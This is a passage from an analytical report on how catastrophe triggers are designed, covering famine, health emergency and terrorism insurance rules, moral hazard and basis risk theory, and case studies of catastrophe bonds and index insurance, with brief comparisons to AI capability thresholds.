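In a district of 500,000 people, the death rate in the third test means 100 deaths a day, or 3,000 a month. At that rate, about 7% of the population would die in a year. All three levels are shares of a population, so inflation does not erode them, and a small district can qualify as easily as a large one.

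The system combines three measures because any one of them can be high without a famine. A measles outbreak can push up the death rate where food is plentiful, and households that expect aid may overstate their hunger in a survey. If all three are high, famine is by far the most likely explanation. Requiring all three delays the classification, because people usually run out of food before their children waste away, and deaths tend to rise last. An area may meet the full definition only after thousands have died. Aid agencies therefore treat phase 4, Emergency, as reason enough for a large response.

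The attribution rule is also strict. Deaths from bombs and bullets do not count towards the death rate, even when the same war is causing the hunger.

The IPC applies the word "catastrophe" to households and "famine" to areas. A family with almost no food is in catastrophe wherever it lives. A district with 15% of its households in catastrophe is not in famine, despite the large number of people affected.

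Wars often make surveys impossible, so the IPC has rules for incomplete evidence. To classify a famine with solid evidence, analysts need reliable data on all three measures. They can classify "famine with reasonable evidence", which earlier IPC manuals called "famine likely", if clear evidence shows that an area has passed two of the levels and they judge from other evidence that it has probably passed the third. Where teams cannot weigh children and measure their height, they can measure the circumference of the upper arm. The level is then 15% of children instead of 30%, because the two methods identify different children.

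A Famine Review Committee of independent experts in food security, nutrition and mortality reviews the evidence when analysts in the country think an area may be in famine, or when they cannot agree. It then decides whether the classification is plausible. The committee does not carry out its own surveys, so it can reject a weak case but cannot collect missing data.

Despite this precision, a classification creates no legal duty. The IPC leaves the formal declaration to governments and senior UN officials, and no donor has to pay anything. A classification has its effect through publicity, which can be considerable, and this is also why governments contest it.

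### International health emergencies

The World Health Organization (WHO) defines a global health emergency without a numerical threshold. Its International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, define a public health emergency of international concern as an "extraordinary event" that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response.

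The regulations have two stages, with different people in charge. In the first, a national government decides whether it must report an event. It answers four questions:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. It must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus or a new type of human influenza, whatever the answers are.

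In the second stage, the WHO's director-general decides whether the event is an international emergency. The director-general must consider the advice of a committee of outside experts, the scientific evidence, the views of the country concerned, and the risks to health and to international traffic. After declaring an emergency, the director-general issues temporary recommendations, such as border screening. These lapse after three months unless the director-general extends them, and governments don't have to follow them.

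There are good reasons not to use a numerical threshold. Twenty cases of an unknown airborne disease may be more alarming than 20,000 cases of a familiar one. Early case counts also depend heavily on how many people a country tests, and a government that feared trade restrictions could stay below any fixed number by testing fewer people. But without a number, nobody can confidently predict when the director-general will act, or show afterwards that a decision was wrong.

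In 2024 the WHO's member states adopted amendments that added a tier above the international emergency, called the "pandemic emergency". The amendments took effect in September 2025, though not for the United States, which rejected them. The new tier applies only to international emergencies caused by a communicable disease. The event must also be spreading widely in several countries, exceed the capacity of their health systems, cause substantial social or economic disruption, and require rapid international action that involves whole governments and societies.

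For the first three conditions, a "high risk" is enough. The director-general can therefore declare a pandemic emergency while hospitals are still coping, if they seem unlikely to cope for long. This standard is closer to the "foreseeable and material risk" in California's SB 53 than to a damage threshold, and neither text specifies how high the risk has to be.

### Terrorism insurance in the United States

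After the attacks of September 2001, many American insurers stopped covering terrorism. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and commits the federal government to sharing very large losses. Whether the government pays depends first on a judgement about what kind of event took place, and then on a series of calculations.

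The Secretary of the Treasury decides whether to certify an attack, and must consult the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. To be certified, an attack must be violent or dangerous, cause damage in the United States (or to certain American aircraft, ships and missions abroad), and be part of an effort to coerce the population or influence the government. The secretary cannot certify an attack that causes $5 million or less in property and casualty insurance losses.

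A loss of more than $5 million permits certification but does not require it. No court can review the decision, and the act sets no deadline for it. The Treasury certified no attacks in the law's first two decades.

Once an attack is certified, the government pays nothing unless insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million across the industry in a calendar year, a condition known as the programme trigger. Each insurer then bears its own losses up to a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines of insurance that the act covers. The government pays 80% of losses above the deductible, until the combined total for the government and insurers reaches $100 billion in a year.

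An insurer that collects $500 million in those premiums has a deductible of $100 million. Suppose it loses $150 million in a certified attack. If the whole industry's losses come to $210 million, the government pays 80% of the insurer's remaining $50 million, or $40 million. The insurer gets nothing if the industry's losses come to $190 million, even though its own loss is the same. The statute's industry-loss trigger therefore creates basis risk for the insurer.

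Congress has raised the programme trigger several times, from $50 million in 2006 to $200 million since 2020, to shift more of the cost to insurers. It has not changed the $5 million level since 2002. The 2019 renewal runs until the end of 2027.

### Comparing the five

| Rule | Measure and level | Relative to capacity? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| US major disaster | Uninsured public costs of $2.01 per resident | Yes, through population | The president |
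| EU Solidarity Fund | Direct damage above €3 billion (2011 prices) or 0.6% of national income | Yes, up to the €3 billion cap | The Commission, then Parliament and governments |
| IPC Famine | 20% of households, 30% of young children and 2 deaths per 10,000 a day | Levels are shares of the population | Analysts, with a review committee |
| WHO emergency | Criteria without numbers | Only in the pandemic tier | The director-general |
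| US terrorism insurance | Insured losses above $5 million to certify, $200 million to pay | Only in each insurer's deductible | The Treasury Secretary |

These thresholds differ in how far they determine the outcome. FEMA's $2.01 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a declaration. The Treasury's $5 million is necessary but not sufficient. Similarly, a country must meet at least one of the EU's thresholds to have a claim, but it still needs approval. The $200 million programme trigger is most like a bond trigger, because payments follow by formula once losses exceed it, but it applies only after an official has made a decision that nobody can appeal. The IPC has the strictest definition of the five, and meeting it has no automatic consequence. Governments might not have accepted such a strict definition if it had obliged them to pay.

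How a rule combines its measures also affects which errors result. The EU requires a disaster to meet only one of two tests, so more disasters qualify. The IPC requires all three of its tests to be met, which reduces false alarms but means that a missing survey can block a finding. The rules on reasonable evidence exist largely to fix that weakness. Anyone who writes a definition with several conditions has to decide what happens when one of them cannot be measured.

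A threshold relative to capacity is closer to what a government wants to know, but it requires a good measure of capacity. Population is a crude measure, since a poor state and a rich state with equal populations have the same FEMA threshold. National income is better, though it is a poor guide to whether a country has enough helicopters or hospital beds. The harm thresholds in OpenAI's framework and in SB 53 don't need a measure of capacity because they use absolute amounts. Under SB 53, a billion dollars of property damage counts the same in Los Angeles as in a small town that it would destroy.

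## The economic theory of trigger design

With an indemnity bond or the EU Solidarity Fund, the party seeking money supplies the figure that determines whether it gets any. Economists have modelled what a self-interested party would do in that position and which triggers would least tempt it to exploit that position. The models assume that people calculate carefully, but real sponsors and officials may not.

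### Moral hazard against basis risk

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) studies contracts in which one party cannot see how much effort the other makes. An extra measurement improves such a contract if it provides information about the hidden effort. For example, an insurer that cannot watch a factory owner maintain the sprinklers might adjust the payout based on the results of a spot check.

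Catastrophe bonds often use measurements for the opposite reason, as *Mickey Mouse and Moral Hazard* (Doherty and Mahul, 2000) pointed out. The owner of Tokyo Disneyland sponsored a bond that paid according to an earthquake's magnitude, location and depth, none of which reveals whether the company had strengthened its buildings. If the company spent $10 million on strengthening them and avoided $30 million of damage, it would keep the whole saving because the payout would stay the same. Under full indemnity cover, the saving would go to the insurer. The ideal trigger therefore follows the sponsor's loss closely but is unaffected by anything the sponsor does.

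An industry index can come close to this if the sponsor is a small part of the industry. In a simplified case that Doherty and Mahul use, the index adds up the losses of n similar insurers, and r is the correlation between any two insurers' losses. The correlation between one insurer's loss and the index is then

ρ = √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

If r is 0.8, ρ is 0.95 with two insurers in the index and 0.90 with 20. An insurer that buys cover on its own share of the index gets back 50 cents of each dollar it adds to its claims when the index has two insurers, and 5 cents when it has 20. The larger index is therefore only slightly less accurate, but it removes most of the incentive to add to claims. Real indices track an insurer's losses less closely than this, because its customers are seldom spread across a region in the same way as the whole industry's.

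Such a trigger is harder to find for disasters that people cause. Doherty and Mahul describe an oil company that explored insurance that would pay out based on the number of barrels it spilled. The company would still have had good reason to clean up quickly, since the payout would not depend on the cost of the damage. But it had some control over whether a spill happened, which nobody has over an earthquake.

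MacMinn and Richter (2014), in *The Choice of Trigger in an Insurance Linked Security*, add the possibility that the sponsor goes bankrupt. Suppose a reinsurer has $500 million and a pandemic brings $800 million of life insurance claims. Stricter checks would cut the claims to $700 million, but the reinsurer would fail either way, so its shareholders would gain nothing. Now suppose the reinsurer has a bond that pays $400 million when national deaths reach a certain level. It survives, and the $100 million that the checks save goes to its shareholders. If it instead has an indemnity bond that covers all claims above $400 million, it also survives, but the saving goes to the bond's investors.

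In their model, more index cover can therefore make a company more careful, but only if the index pays in the years when the company would otherwise fail. A badly matched index could leave it bankrupt anyway. Indemnity cover never makes a company more careful than it would be with no cover.

Most sponsors nevertheless choose indemnity triggers, partly because investors and reinsurers have other ways to limit moral hazard. They can make the sponsor keep part of each loss, inspect its claims, or charge it more after a bad year. Investors who expect inflated losses will also pay less for the bond, so the sponsor bears some of the cost in advance. Lee and Yu (2002), in *Pricing default-risky CAT bonds with moral hazard and basis risk*, found in simulations that both moral hazard and basis risk lowered bond prices substantially.

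A sponsor can also combine the two kinds of cover. If an index bond pays $80 million on a $100 million loss, a separate policy, called gap insurance, can cover some of the remaining $20 million. *Moral Hazard, Basis Risk, and Gap Insurance* (Doherty and Richter, 2002) shows that if the index cover has no transaction costs and its payout is positively correlated with the loss, the buyer always takes some of both. The paper's results depend heavily on transaction costs, and two contracts usually cost more to arrange than one. The gap policy also brings back some moral hazard, since the last dollar of loss falls under it.

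### Why a cautious buyer may want little cover

With ordinary insurance, more cautious people want more cover. *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance* (Clarke, 2011) shows that basis risk can reverse this. Its model has four states, because a loss may or may not happen and the index may or may not pay.

Suppose a farmer has $1,500 and a one-in-three chance of losing $1,000. Index insurance also pays in one year out of three, but it misses a third of the losses. Full cover pays $1,000 and costs $400, 1.2 times the average payout.

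| State | Probability | Wealth without cover | Wealth with full cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss, no payout | 5/9 | $1,500 | $1,100 |
| No loss, payout | 1/9 | $1,500 | $2,100 |
| Loss, payout | 2/9 | $500 | $1,100 |
| Loss, no payout | 1/9 | $500 | $100 |

Without cover, the farmer never has less than $500. With full cover, the farmer has a one-in-nine chance of losing both the crop and the premium and ending up with $100. Someone who cared only about the worst outcome would refuse the policy at any price. Someone indifferent to risk would also refuse it, because it costs more than it pays on average. Only people between these extremes buy it, and they buy limited amounts.

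Economists often measure caution with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is zero for someone indifferent to risk. If this farmer's coefficient is the same at every level of wealth, the best amount of cover under Clarke's equations is about 21% of the loss when the coefficient is 2, 11% when it is 5, and less than 6% when it is 10.

A higher price can remove demand altogether. No risk-averse person should buy if the premium is at least as large as the average payout in a year with a loss, because the policy then leaves them no better off, on average, in those years. In the example, that threshold is $667. Even at $600, nobody whose aversion to risk falls as they get richer should cover more than 5.4% of the loss.

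Clarke applied the model to maize policies that farmers in one developing country could buy in 2009, using 261 matched records of harvests and weather. In five of the 13 worst harvests, the policies would have paid nothing. Payouts would have averaged 52% of the maximum in those 13 and 29.7% across all the records. On these figures, no rational risk-averse farmer would pay more than about 1.75 times the average payout. Earlier research that Clarke cites found that unsubsidised policies in India cost between 1.75 and 5.26 times the average payout. Thirteen harvests is a small sample. The records are also averages for whole subdistricts, so the index could fit an individual farm even less well.

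In Clarke's model, farmers can choose only how much cover to buy. Lichtenberg and Iglesias let farmers choose the trigger level as well, and their analysis suggests that risk-averse farmers would prefer cover for catastrophes only, even if that increases basis risk. *The Insurance is the Lemon* (Hartman-Glaser and Hébert, 2020) shows that people may refuse an index-linked contract if only the other side knows how well the index works.

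Some remedies help with only one of the two errors. In the United States, the insurer FloodFlash requires proof of some damage before it pays, according to *When Indemnity Insurance Fails* (2025). This prevents payouts without a loss but doesn't help a customer whose house floods while the sensor reading stays below the trigger. Refunding the premium in such cases would help the most cautious buyers more. Clarke shows that they would then want full cover, provided the combined premium was less than the loss.

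A dangerous model that stays below an AI capability threshold is like a loss that triggers no payout. A company or government that has dropped other precautions because it trusts the threshold may be worse off than if it had no threshold.

### Sharp lines and graded payments

Suppose a sponsor receives $100 million if a measured value is 500 or more and nothing if it is lower. Raising the value from 499 to 500 is then worth $100 million to the sponsor. If the payment instead rises evenly from zero to $100 million over 50 units, raising the value by one unit within that range is worth $2 million.

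Manipulation pays when

cost of moving the measure < gain in payment

The cost includes any expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the punishment. If each unit costs $5 million to move, a sponsor with the sharp trigger gains from cheating whenever the true value is fewer than 20 units below the line. With the graded trigger, the sponsor would pay $5 million for each $2 million it gained, so it has no reason to cheat.

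Grading the payout does not help if manipulation is cheap. If moving the value by one unit costs $1 million, the sponsor gains $2 million for every $1 million it spends and would push the value to a full payout. A stepped payout falls between a single threshold and a graded payout. With five steps of $20 million each, there are five thresholds to dispute, but each is worth a fifth as much as a single threshold would be.

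Honest parties have a similar incentive to dispute a measurement. Lawyers who can raise the chance of a $100 million payout from 40% to 60% are worth up to $20 million to the sponsor. With the graded trigger, a dispute over one unit is worth at most $2 million.

A sponsor might also make the damage itself worse. *Optimal Catastrophe Bond Design and its Applications to Climate Change Risk* (Medina and Wei, 2026) adopts a rule against this, that the payout should not rise by more than a dollar for each extra dollar of loss. The graded indemnity bond in the earlier example meets the rule because it pays 40 cents per dollar. An all-or-nothing indemnity bond breaks it, because a sponsor whose losses are $1 million short of triggering a $100 million payout could destroy $1 million of its own property and come out $99 million ahead. The rule cannot stop a sponsor from reporting false losses, however,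 because inventing a dollar of damage costs it almost nothing.

Medina and Wei prove that, among the payouts this rule allows, a risk-averse sponsor does best with one that starts at an attachment point and then rises dollar for dollar with losses until the bond runs out. Any other permitted design with the same average payout gives the sponsor more after smaller losses and less after larger ones. This is good support for graded payments, but the proof identifies only the best graded design, because the rule excludes sharp triggers. It also covers only indemnity triggers. Stepped payouts have a separate advantage for parametric bonds. Earlier research reviewed in *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (Ery and Koch, 2026) found that they had less basis risk than all-or-nothing payouts.

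Sharp triggers are still simple to explain and quick to apply, and some decisions, such as whether a president declares a disaster, are hard to make in degrees. A threshold for halting AI development is similarly sharp, but the developer gains by staying below it. If a delay would cost the developer $100 million, it has a financial reason to spend anything less than that on keeping the measured value down. The developer could still make the steps before a halt gradual, for example by adding safeguards as test results rise.

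### When a proxy stops working

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start to aim at it. The economist Charles Goodhart's own version, from 1975, was that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways in which this can happen, and each has a counterpart in insurance:

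- Regressional: the proxy is imperfect, so the best-looking cases are partly lucky. If a modeller tries 200 weather stations and picks the one that best matched past losses, it will probably match future losses less well.
- Extremal: the relationship changes outside the usual range. A damage formula based on moderate storms may fail in the worst hurricane on record.
- Causal: the proxy goes along with the outcome but does not cause it. Careful owners may be more likely to buy smoke alarms, but a discount for alarms will not make careless owners careful.
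- Adversarial: somebody who gains from the measure manipulates it.

Only the last of these requires bad intent.

How badly a proxy fails depends largely on its rare, extreme errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies how well a measure correlates with the true goal as someone pushes the measure higher. If very large gaps between the two are common enough (a long or heavy tail), the correlation can disappear and further pushing becomes useless, which the paper calls the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, further pushing makes the true outcome worse.

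Suppose 1,000 districts report flood losses, with true losses of up to $10 million each, and a government sends aid to the ten that report the most. If no report is wrong by more than $1 million, most of the aid goes to places that suffered badly. But if clerks in ten random districts each add $50 million by mistake, those districts get all the aid, and the result is no better than choosing ten districts by lottery. If the least damaged districts invent large losses, the result is worse than a lottery. Catastrophe triggers are vulnerable to this problem because they are designed to select extreme values.

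*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the simplifying assumption that the size of the gap between a measure and the true goal is unrelated to the goal. Doing so does not change the nature of Goodhart's effect when extreme values of both the gap and the goal are rare.

A proxy can stay reliable after money depends on it if nobody with a stake in the payout can influence it. No sponsor can change the magnitude of an earthquake, for example. The link between magnitude and damage may still weaken if owners strengthen their buildings, but that is a good outcome. A measure that people can influence can also stay reliable if faking it costs more than they would gain, or if the only practical way to change it is to change the harm itself. An AI developer that tests its own models has less of this protection, because it can choose how hard to look for a dangerous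 ability.

### Predictions

If these models are right, the evidence should show several patterns:

1. Sponsors with indemnity cover take less care to limit losses than similar sponsors with index cover. Götze and Gürtler (2020), in *Risk transfer and moral hazard*, test this on US insurers.
2. Few people buy index insurance at high prices, and the most cautious buy less than the moderately cautious.
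3. Where people can influence a measure cheaply, an unusual number of values fall just on the profitable side of a sharp line. This should not happen with measures that nobody can influence, such as a hurricane's central pressure.
4. Disputes are more common near sharp lines than within graded ranges, and parties spend more on them when more money is at stake.
5. A proxy that people can manipulate follows harm less closely after money or legal duties come to depend on it.

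Under the third prediction, reported damage should cluster just above a threshold that triggers aid, and measured danger should cluster just below a threshold that imposes burdens.

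## Catastrophe bonds and index policies that were put to the test

A trigger usually fails its buyer for one of three reasons. The parties may have chosen a poor trigger that works exactly as written, in which case they need a new contract. The model that turns measurements into a payout may contain an error, which needs correcting. Or someone may have tampered with the data, in which case the instruments need better protection.

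A policy can also be working as intended when it doesn't pay out. A government that buys cover only against the rarest storms pays a lower premium and should expect no payout after a lesser storm, even a damaging one.

We can learn from six well-known cases how disputes and tampering happen, but not how often. Reporters and lawyers study disputed payouts. Few people write about a bond that pays on time, and even fewer about one that rightly pays nothing. The published cases also leave out any tampering that nobody discovered.

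### Mexico and Hurricane Patricia

In 2012 Mexico's disaster fund, Fonden, arranged cover through a bond called MultiCat Mexico. One class of its notes, worth $100 million, covered hurricanes along the Pacific coast. Investors would lose everything if a storm's central pressure was 920 millibars or less, half if it was between 921 and 932, and nothing if it was above 932 (Insurance Journal, 2015).

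The calculation agent, AIR Worldwide, had to take the pressures from the US National Hurricane Center's "best track", a reconstruction of the storm that forecasters finish weeks or months afterwards. This mattered because the forecasters revised their first estimates.

Hurricane Patricia came ashore in the state of Jalisco on October 23, 2015, hours after becoming the strongest hurricane on record in the eastern Pacific or North Atlantic. Forecasters first estimated its landfall pressure at 920 millibars, which pointed to a full payout. The following February, they published a final estimate of 932, give or take 2 or 3. They inferred it from readings such as 934.2 millibars at a weather station on the coast and 937.8 measured by a storm chaser slightly inland. The storm had weakened faster than they realised at the time, according to *Hurricane Patricia* (Kimberlain, Blake and Cangialosi,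 2016).

The payout depended on the storm's pressure as it entered the bond's trigger zone, which began offshore, where the pressure was lower than at landfall. Under the contract, AIR had to estimate that pressure by drawing a straight line between the best-track points on either side of the boundary. One market participant who did so got about 923 millibars, according to Artemis' *MultiCat Mexico 2012 Class C cat bond notes officially a 50% loss*. AIR ruled that investors had lost half their principal, and Mexico was due $50 million.

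Mexico therefore missed another $50 million by about 3 millibars. On the same straight line, the full payout would have required a landfall pressure of roughly 928 millibars, which is just outside the forecasters' margin of error. The line is also open to question, because it starts just below 880 millibars, five hours before landfall, and an aircraft measured about 903 millibars between then and landfall. A line drawn from that later reading gives roughly 921 millibars at the boundary, if the storm moved at a steady speed.

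Investors also complained. They had waited three and a half months for a type of trigger that is supposed to settle quickly. The contract apparently set a deadline, after which AIR would have had to use the original data. If the forecasters had taken much longer over their report, investors would probably have lost the whole $100 million. Investors also could not find out how much weight the forecasters had given to the storm chaser's barometer. Tom Johansmeyer argued in Verisk's *How Mexico Could Benefit from Industry Catastrophe Loss Aggregation* that a commercial company should report the data in such deals, though Verisk sells such a service.

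This was the second time a revision had decided the payout. After Hurricane Odile in 2014, the forecasters changed their pressure figure from 930 to 941 millibars, which turned a likely half payout into none. AIR reported that result in late December, about three months after the storm, according to Artemis' *No Odile loss for MultiCat Mexico 2012 catastrophe bond*. The two revisions, of 11 and 12 millibars, were each about as large as the range of pressures that paid half.

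Everyone followed the contract, and the forecasters had no stake in the result. Mexico also came out of Patricia reasonably well, because the storm hit a thinly populated coast, where it directly killed two people and did far less damage than it would have done in a city. But the parties chose a poor trigger, because the payout changed in steps of $50 million depending on the storm's pressure, which nobody could measure to the nearest few millibars.

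Mexico's later bond used a looser pressure limit. According to Insurance Journal's *Otis Likely to Be One of Costliest Hurricanes for Mexico Insurance Market* (2023), the trigger started at 935 millibars when Hurricane Otis struck Acapulco that year, and brokers expected a reading of 923 to cost investors in a $125 million class between 25% and 50% of their money. Payouts could apparently now start at less than half of investors' money.

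### Jamaica after Beryl

Jamaica's bonds avoid the long wait by using the track data that the Hurricane Center publishes during and just after a storm. The World Bank (2024) issued the second bond in April 2024, and it provided $150 million of cover for four hurricane seasons. Its trigger divides the island and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes, each with its own pressure limit. If a storm's centre crosses a box with a pressure at or below the limit, Jamaica gets at least 30% of the money, and the share rises linearly to 100% for stronger storms. Most of the scale is graded, but the payout still jumps from zero to $45 million at the limit.

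Hurricane Beryl tested the bond within ten weeks. On July 3, 2024, the storm's centre passed 15 to 20 nautical miles south of Jamaica's coast (Beven, Fritz and Alaka, 2025, *Hurricane Beryl*). Four people died there and the government declared the whole island a disaster area, but the bond paid nothing.

At its closest, Beryl had a central pressure of about 959 millibars. *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe*, an early analysis by Artemis, found that the storm had crossed two boxes, with limits of 950 and 940 millibars. The nearest other box had a limit of 960, so the same storm on a slightly different path could have triggered the bond. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that Plenum Investments, which held some of the notes, counted six boxes on Beryl's path but agreed that the pressure was too high in all of them.

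Experts disagree about how close the bond came to paying. Conor Meenan of the Centre for Disaster Protection, a London research group, calculated that it would have paid if Beryl had passed 15 kilometres further north or if its pressure had been 10 millibars lower (Meenan, in *Hurricane Beryl*). Robert Muir-Wood of the modelling firm Moody's put the gap at one or two millibars in one or two zones (Fortune, *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond, delivering a big win*, 2024). The limits that Artemis lists fit Meenan's figure better.

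The sharpest criticism came from Ahmed and Rambarran (2024), two advisers to finance ministers and development bodies in vulnerable countries. In *World Bank Should Course-Correct for More Flexible Cat Bond Trigger Conditions*, they objected that the conditions were "hard and specific" and protected investors better than they protected Jamaica. The country was paying about $10.5 million a year for the cover, and had also received nothing from its first, donor-funded bond, which ran from 2021 to 2023. Ahmed and Rambarran wanted the World Bank to combine measurements with softer conditions, such as a declared state of emergency. Caribbean heads of government called for an examination of catastrophe bonds the following month.

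A trigger based on an emergency declaration would have paid out after Beryl, but Jamaica's government, which sponsors the bond, decides whether to declare an emergency. Investors would want a higher return to let the sponsor control the payout, or would refuse to buy.

#### Did Jamaica choose the gap?

The World Bank argued in its defence that Jamaica got what it had bought. Michael Bennett, who runs the bank's structured finance team, told Fortune that the parameter "isn't the fine print, it is the print." His colleague George Richardson added that a bond that paid out more often would cost more.

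The best evidence for this defence predates the storm. When the bank priced the bond in April 2024, Jamaica's finance minister, Nigel Clarke, said it was meant to pay for emergencies after "a direct hit by a high intensity hurricane". Beryl's centre never reached land in Jamaica. The modelling firm had put the chance of any payout at 2.34% a year, so there was roughly a 91% chance that the bond would pay nothing over its four seasons.

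Meenan adds three arguments. Beryl caused about $200 million in damage, or 1.1% of GDP, making it only the fifth most costly storm in 25 years relative to the size of the economy. The finance ministry had said publicly that it did not expect every storm to trigger every instrument. And Jamaica had other money available, including $26.9 million from CCRIF, a regional insurance pool, and a $207 million credit line from the Inter-American Development Bank, which it apparently did not need to use.

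The first and third arguments depend on an early damage estimate that now looks much too low. Beven and colleagues put damage and losses in Jamaica at $995 million, five times the early estimate. That is over 5% of GDP, about twice the share that Meenan gives for Hurricane Dean in 2007. In the storms he compares, the government bore between 19% and 95% of the cost. At those shares, its bill from the $995 million would be between $190 million and $945 million, and the other funds would cover only the low end of that range.

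The minister's statement and the modelled probability don't depend on the damage estimate. Jamaica seems to have deliberately left storms like Beryl to its other funds, and the trigger worked as the contract specified. It is less clear that the government knew, when it chose the threshold, how much damage a hurricane could do without coming ashore.

Some buyers want this kind of mismatch with general losses. When the American railway Amtrak sponsored a bond in 2015, some investors declined to buy it because it might pay after a storm that caused insurers no major loss, according to Artemis' *Is ‘basis risk’ the right question when considering parametric triggers?* Amtrak was worried about sea water on its own tracks and trains, so insurers' losses elsewhere didn't matter to it.

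### Jamaica after Melissa

Hurricane Melissa made landfall in south-western Jamaica on October 28, 2025, with an estimated central pressure of 892 millibars, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025). The center's final report gives the same pressure and lists 45 deaths in Jamaica and $8.8 billion of damage, about 41% of GDP, according to The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026).

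AIR concluded from the storm's path and pressure that Jamaica should get the full $150 million, and the World Bank (2025) announced this on November 7. *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid* (You) reports that the government had the money by December. Mexico had waited longer just to learn how much it would receive.

Melissa showed that catastrophe bonds can pay quickly, but it gave little evidence of whether the limits were in the right place, because a direct hit at 892 millibars would have set off almost any hurricane trigger, including a badly chosen one. The payout also covered less than 2% of the damage. Melissa is therefore weaker proof that the design works than supporters of catastrophe bonds claim. Mid-range storms like Beryl are a much harder test, and the bond faced only one.

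Jamaica bought a larger bond in May 2026. It kept the 19 boxes, the central pressure measure and the 30% minimum payout, despite the criticism after Beryl.

| | 2024 bond | 2026 bond |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | $150 million | $200 million |
| Modelled chance of a payout each year | 2.34% | 3.86% |
| Investors' annual risk margin | 7.00% | 6.75% |
| Modelling firm and calculation agent | AIR Worldwide | Moody's RMS |

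The new bond is modelled to pay about once in 26 years, compared with once in 42 for the old one. Part of the difference may come from the change of modelling firm, since two firms can give different probabilities for the same trigger. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) gives an expected loss of 2.48% a year, so investors earn a margin of 2.7 times that. The price per dollar of cover fell slightly even though the modelled risk rose. Richardson's trade-off between price and frequency still applies at any one moment, but market prices had fallen between the two bonds. The World Bank (2026) reported that investors wanted more of the bond than it had first planned to sell.

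### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank set up its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, when international help came late. In 2017 it sold $320 million of bonds in two classes and arranged further insurance through derivatives. The riskier class covered several diseases, including Ebola and new coronaviruses, and the safer one covered pandemic influenza and coronaviruses.

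A single measurement was not enough for an epidemic, so the contracts combined several conditions. For a coronavirus, the safer class required more than 2,500 deaths in the countries covered, according to Next Finance's *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*. The riskier class required 250. A payout also required at least 20 deaths in a second country, 12 weeks to have passed since the outbreak began, and a growing number of cases. All the conditions had to be met at the same time, as with the IPC's definition of famine.

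An Ebola outbreak in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo killed about 2,300 people between August 2018 and June 2020, nine times the 250 deaths at which the bonds' Ebola cover could start. But the bonds also required 20 deaths in a second country, and only a few infected people died in neighbouring Uganda, so the bonds paid nothing.

The facility did send Congo about $60 million from a separate, donor-funded cash window with less strict conditions. The bank could also fairly say that it had designed the bonds for epidemics that cross borders. But under the second-country test, a country that pays to stop a disease at its border gets no help from the bonds. Critics, including the former World Bank economist Olga Jonas, argued that the conditions would release money too late to contain an outbreak.

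According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), AIR, again the calculation agent, reported on April 17, 2020 that COVID-19 had finally met all the conditions for size, spread and growth. Ten days later, the facility's steering body allocated $195.84 million, the most the facility could pay for a coronavirus. Investors in the riskier bonds lost their entire $95 million, those in the safer class lost about a sixth of their $225 million, and the derivatives supplied the rest of the payout.

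The allocation came almost three months after the WHO declared an international emergency. It averaged about $3 million for each of 64 countries, a small sum compared with what a rich country could spend on protective equipment.

The trigger was arguably early for the countries it was meant to help. When it was met, the world's poorest countries had reported 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the global total, and most of them still had time to prepare. But many were doing very little testing, so the true number of infections was certainly higher. Meenan points out in *The future of pandemic financing* that the facility also paid out more than governments had put into it. That is a fair answer to the charge that it enriched investors at public expense, though that result depended on a pandemic arriving within three years.

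The model and the data worked in both outbreaks. The bank and its investors had chosen trigger conditions that suited a slow decision about who should lose money, but health workers needed cash in the first few weeks. According to *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, there are no established standards for building such triggers. The World Bank shelved a planned second version of the facility in 2020, as Devex's *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* reported, and closed the original in April 2021.

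### Malawi's drought and the wrong maize

African Risk Capacity is an African Union agency whose insurance arm sells drought cover to governments. Its policies have a modelled-loss trigger. Software uses satellite rainfall estimates to calculate how much water the crops received at each stage of growth, then estimates how many people the drought will affect. The policy pays if the estimated cost of helping them passes an agreed level.

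Malawi paid almost $5 million for a policy covering the 2015–16 growing season. The rains failed, and in April 2016 the president declared a national disaster. At least 6.5 million people, more than a third of the population, needed food aid. The software used to determine the payout estimated the number at about 21,000, so the policy paid nothing.

The agency investigated and found that the software had the right rainfall data but the wrong variety of maize. It assumed a variety that takes four months or more to ripen, but many farmers had planted one that ripens in about three. A crop needs the most water around flowering. If the rain stops in those weeks, the harvest is ruined, while a slower variety may still have time to recover when the rain returns.

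With the shorter season entered, the model estimated a loss large enough to trigger a payout. The agency agreed in November 2016 to pay $8.1 million, and the money reached Malawi in January 2017, nine months after the disaster declaration. The charity ActionAid criticised the scheme for paying so late and so little when the food crisis required several hundred million dollars. The agency replied that national experts had helped choose the crop settings, as they do in every member country, and that farmers' choice of seed had since changed.

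Correcting every factual input would have made Malawi's policy pay under the terms the buyer had agreed to. The same check would not have changed the result for Jamaica's bond after Beryl, because its inputs were already accurate and only different terms would have produced a payout.

The agency could repair its mistake because it belongs to the governments it insures. Investors in a catastrophe bond probably wouldn't agree to rerun a model after the event, with some justification, because a buyer will look for errors only when the result is too low. If Malawi's software had overstated the drought, the government would have had little reason to send anyone to check the maize.

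### Mariah Re and the revised loss data

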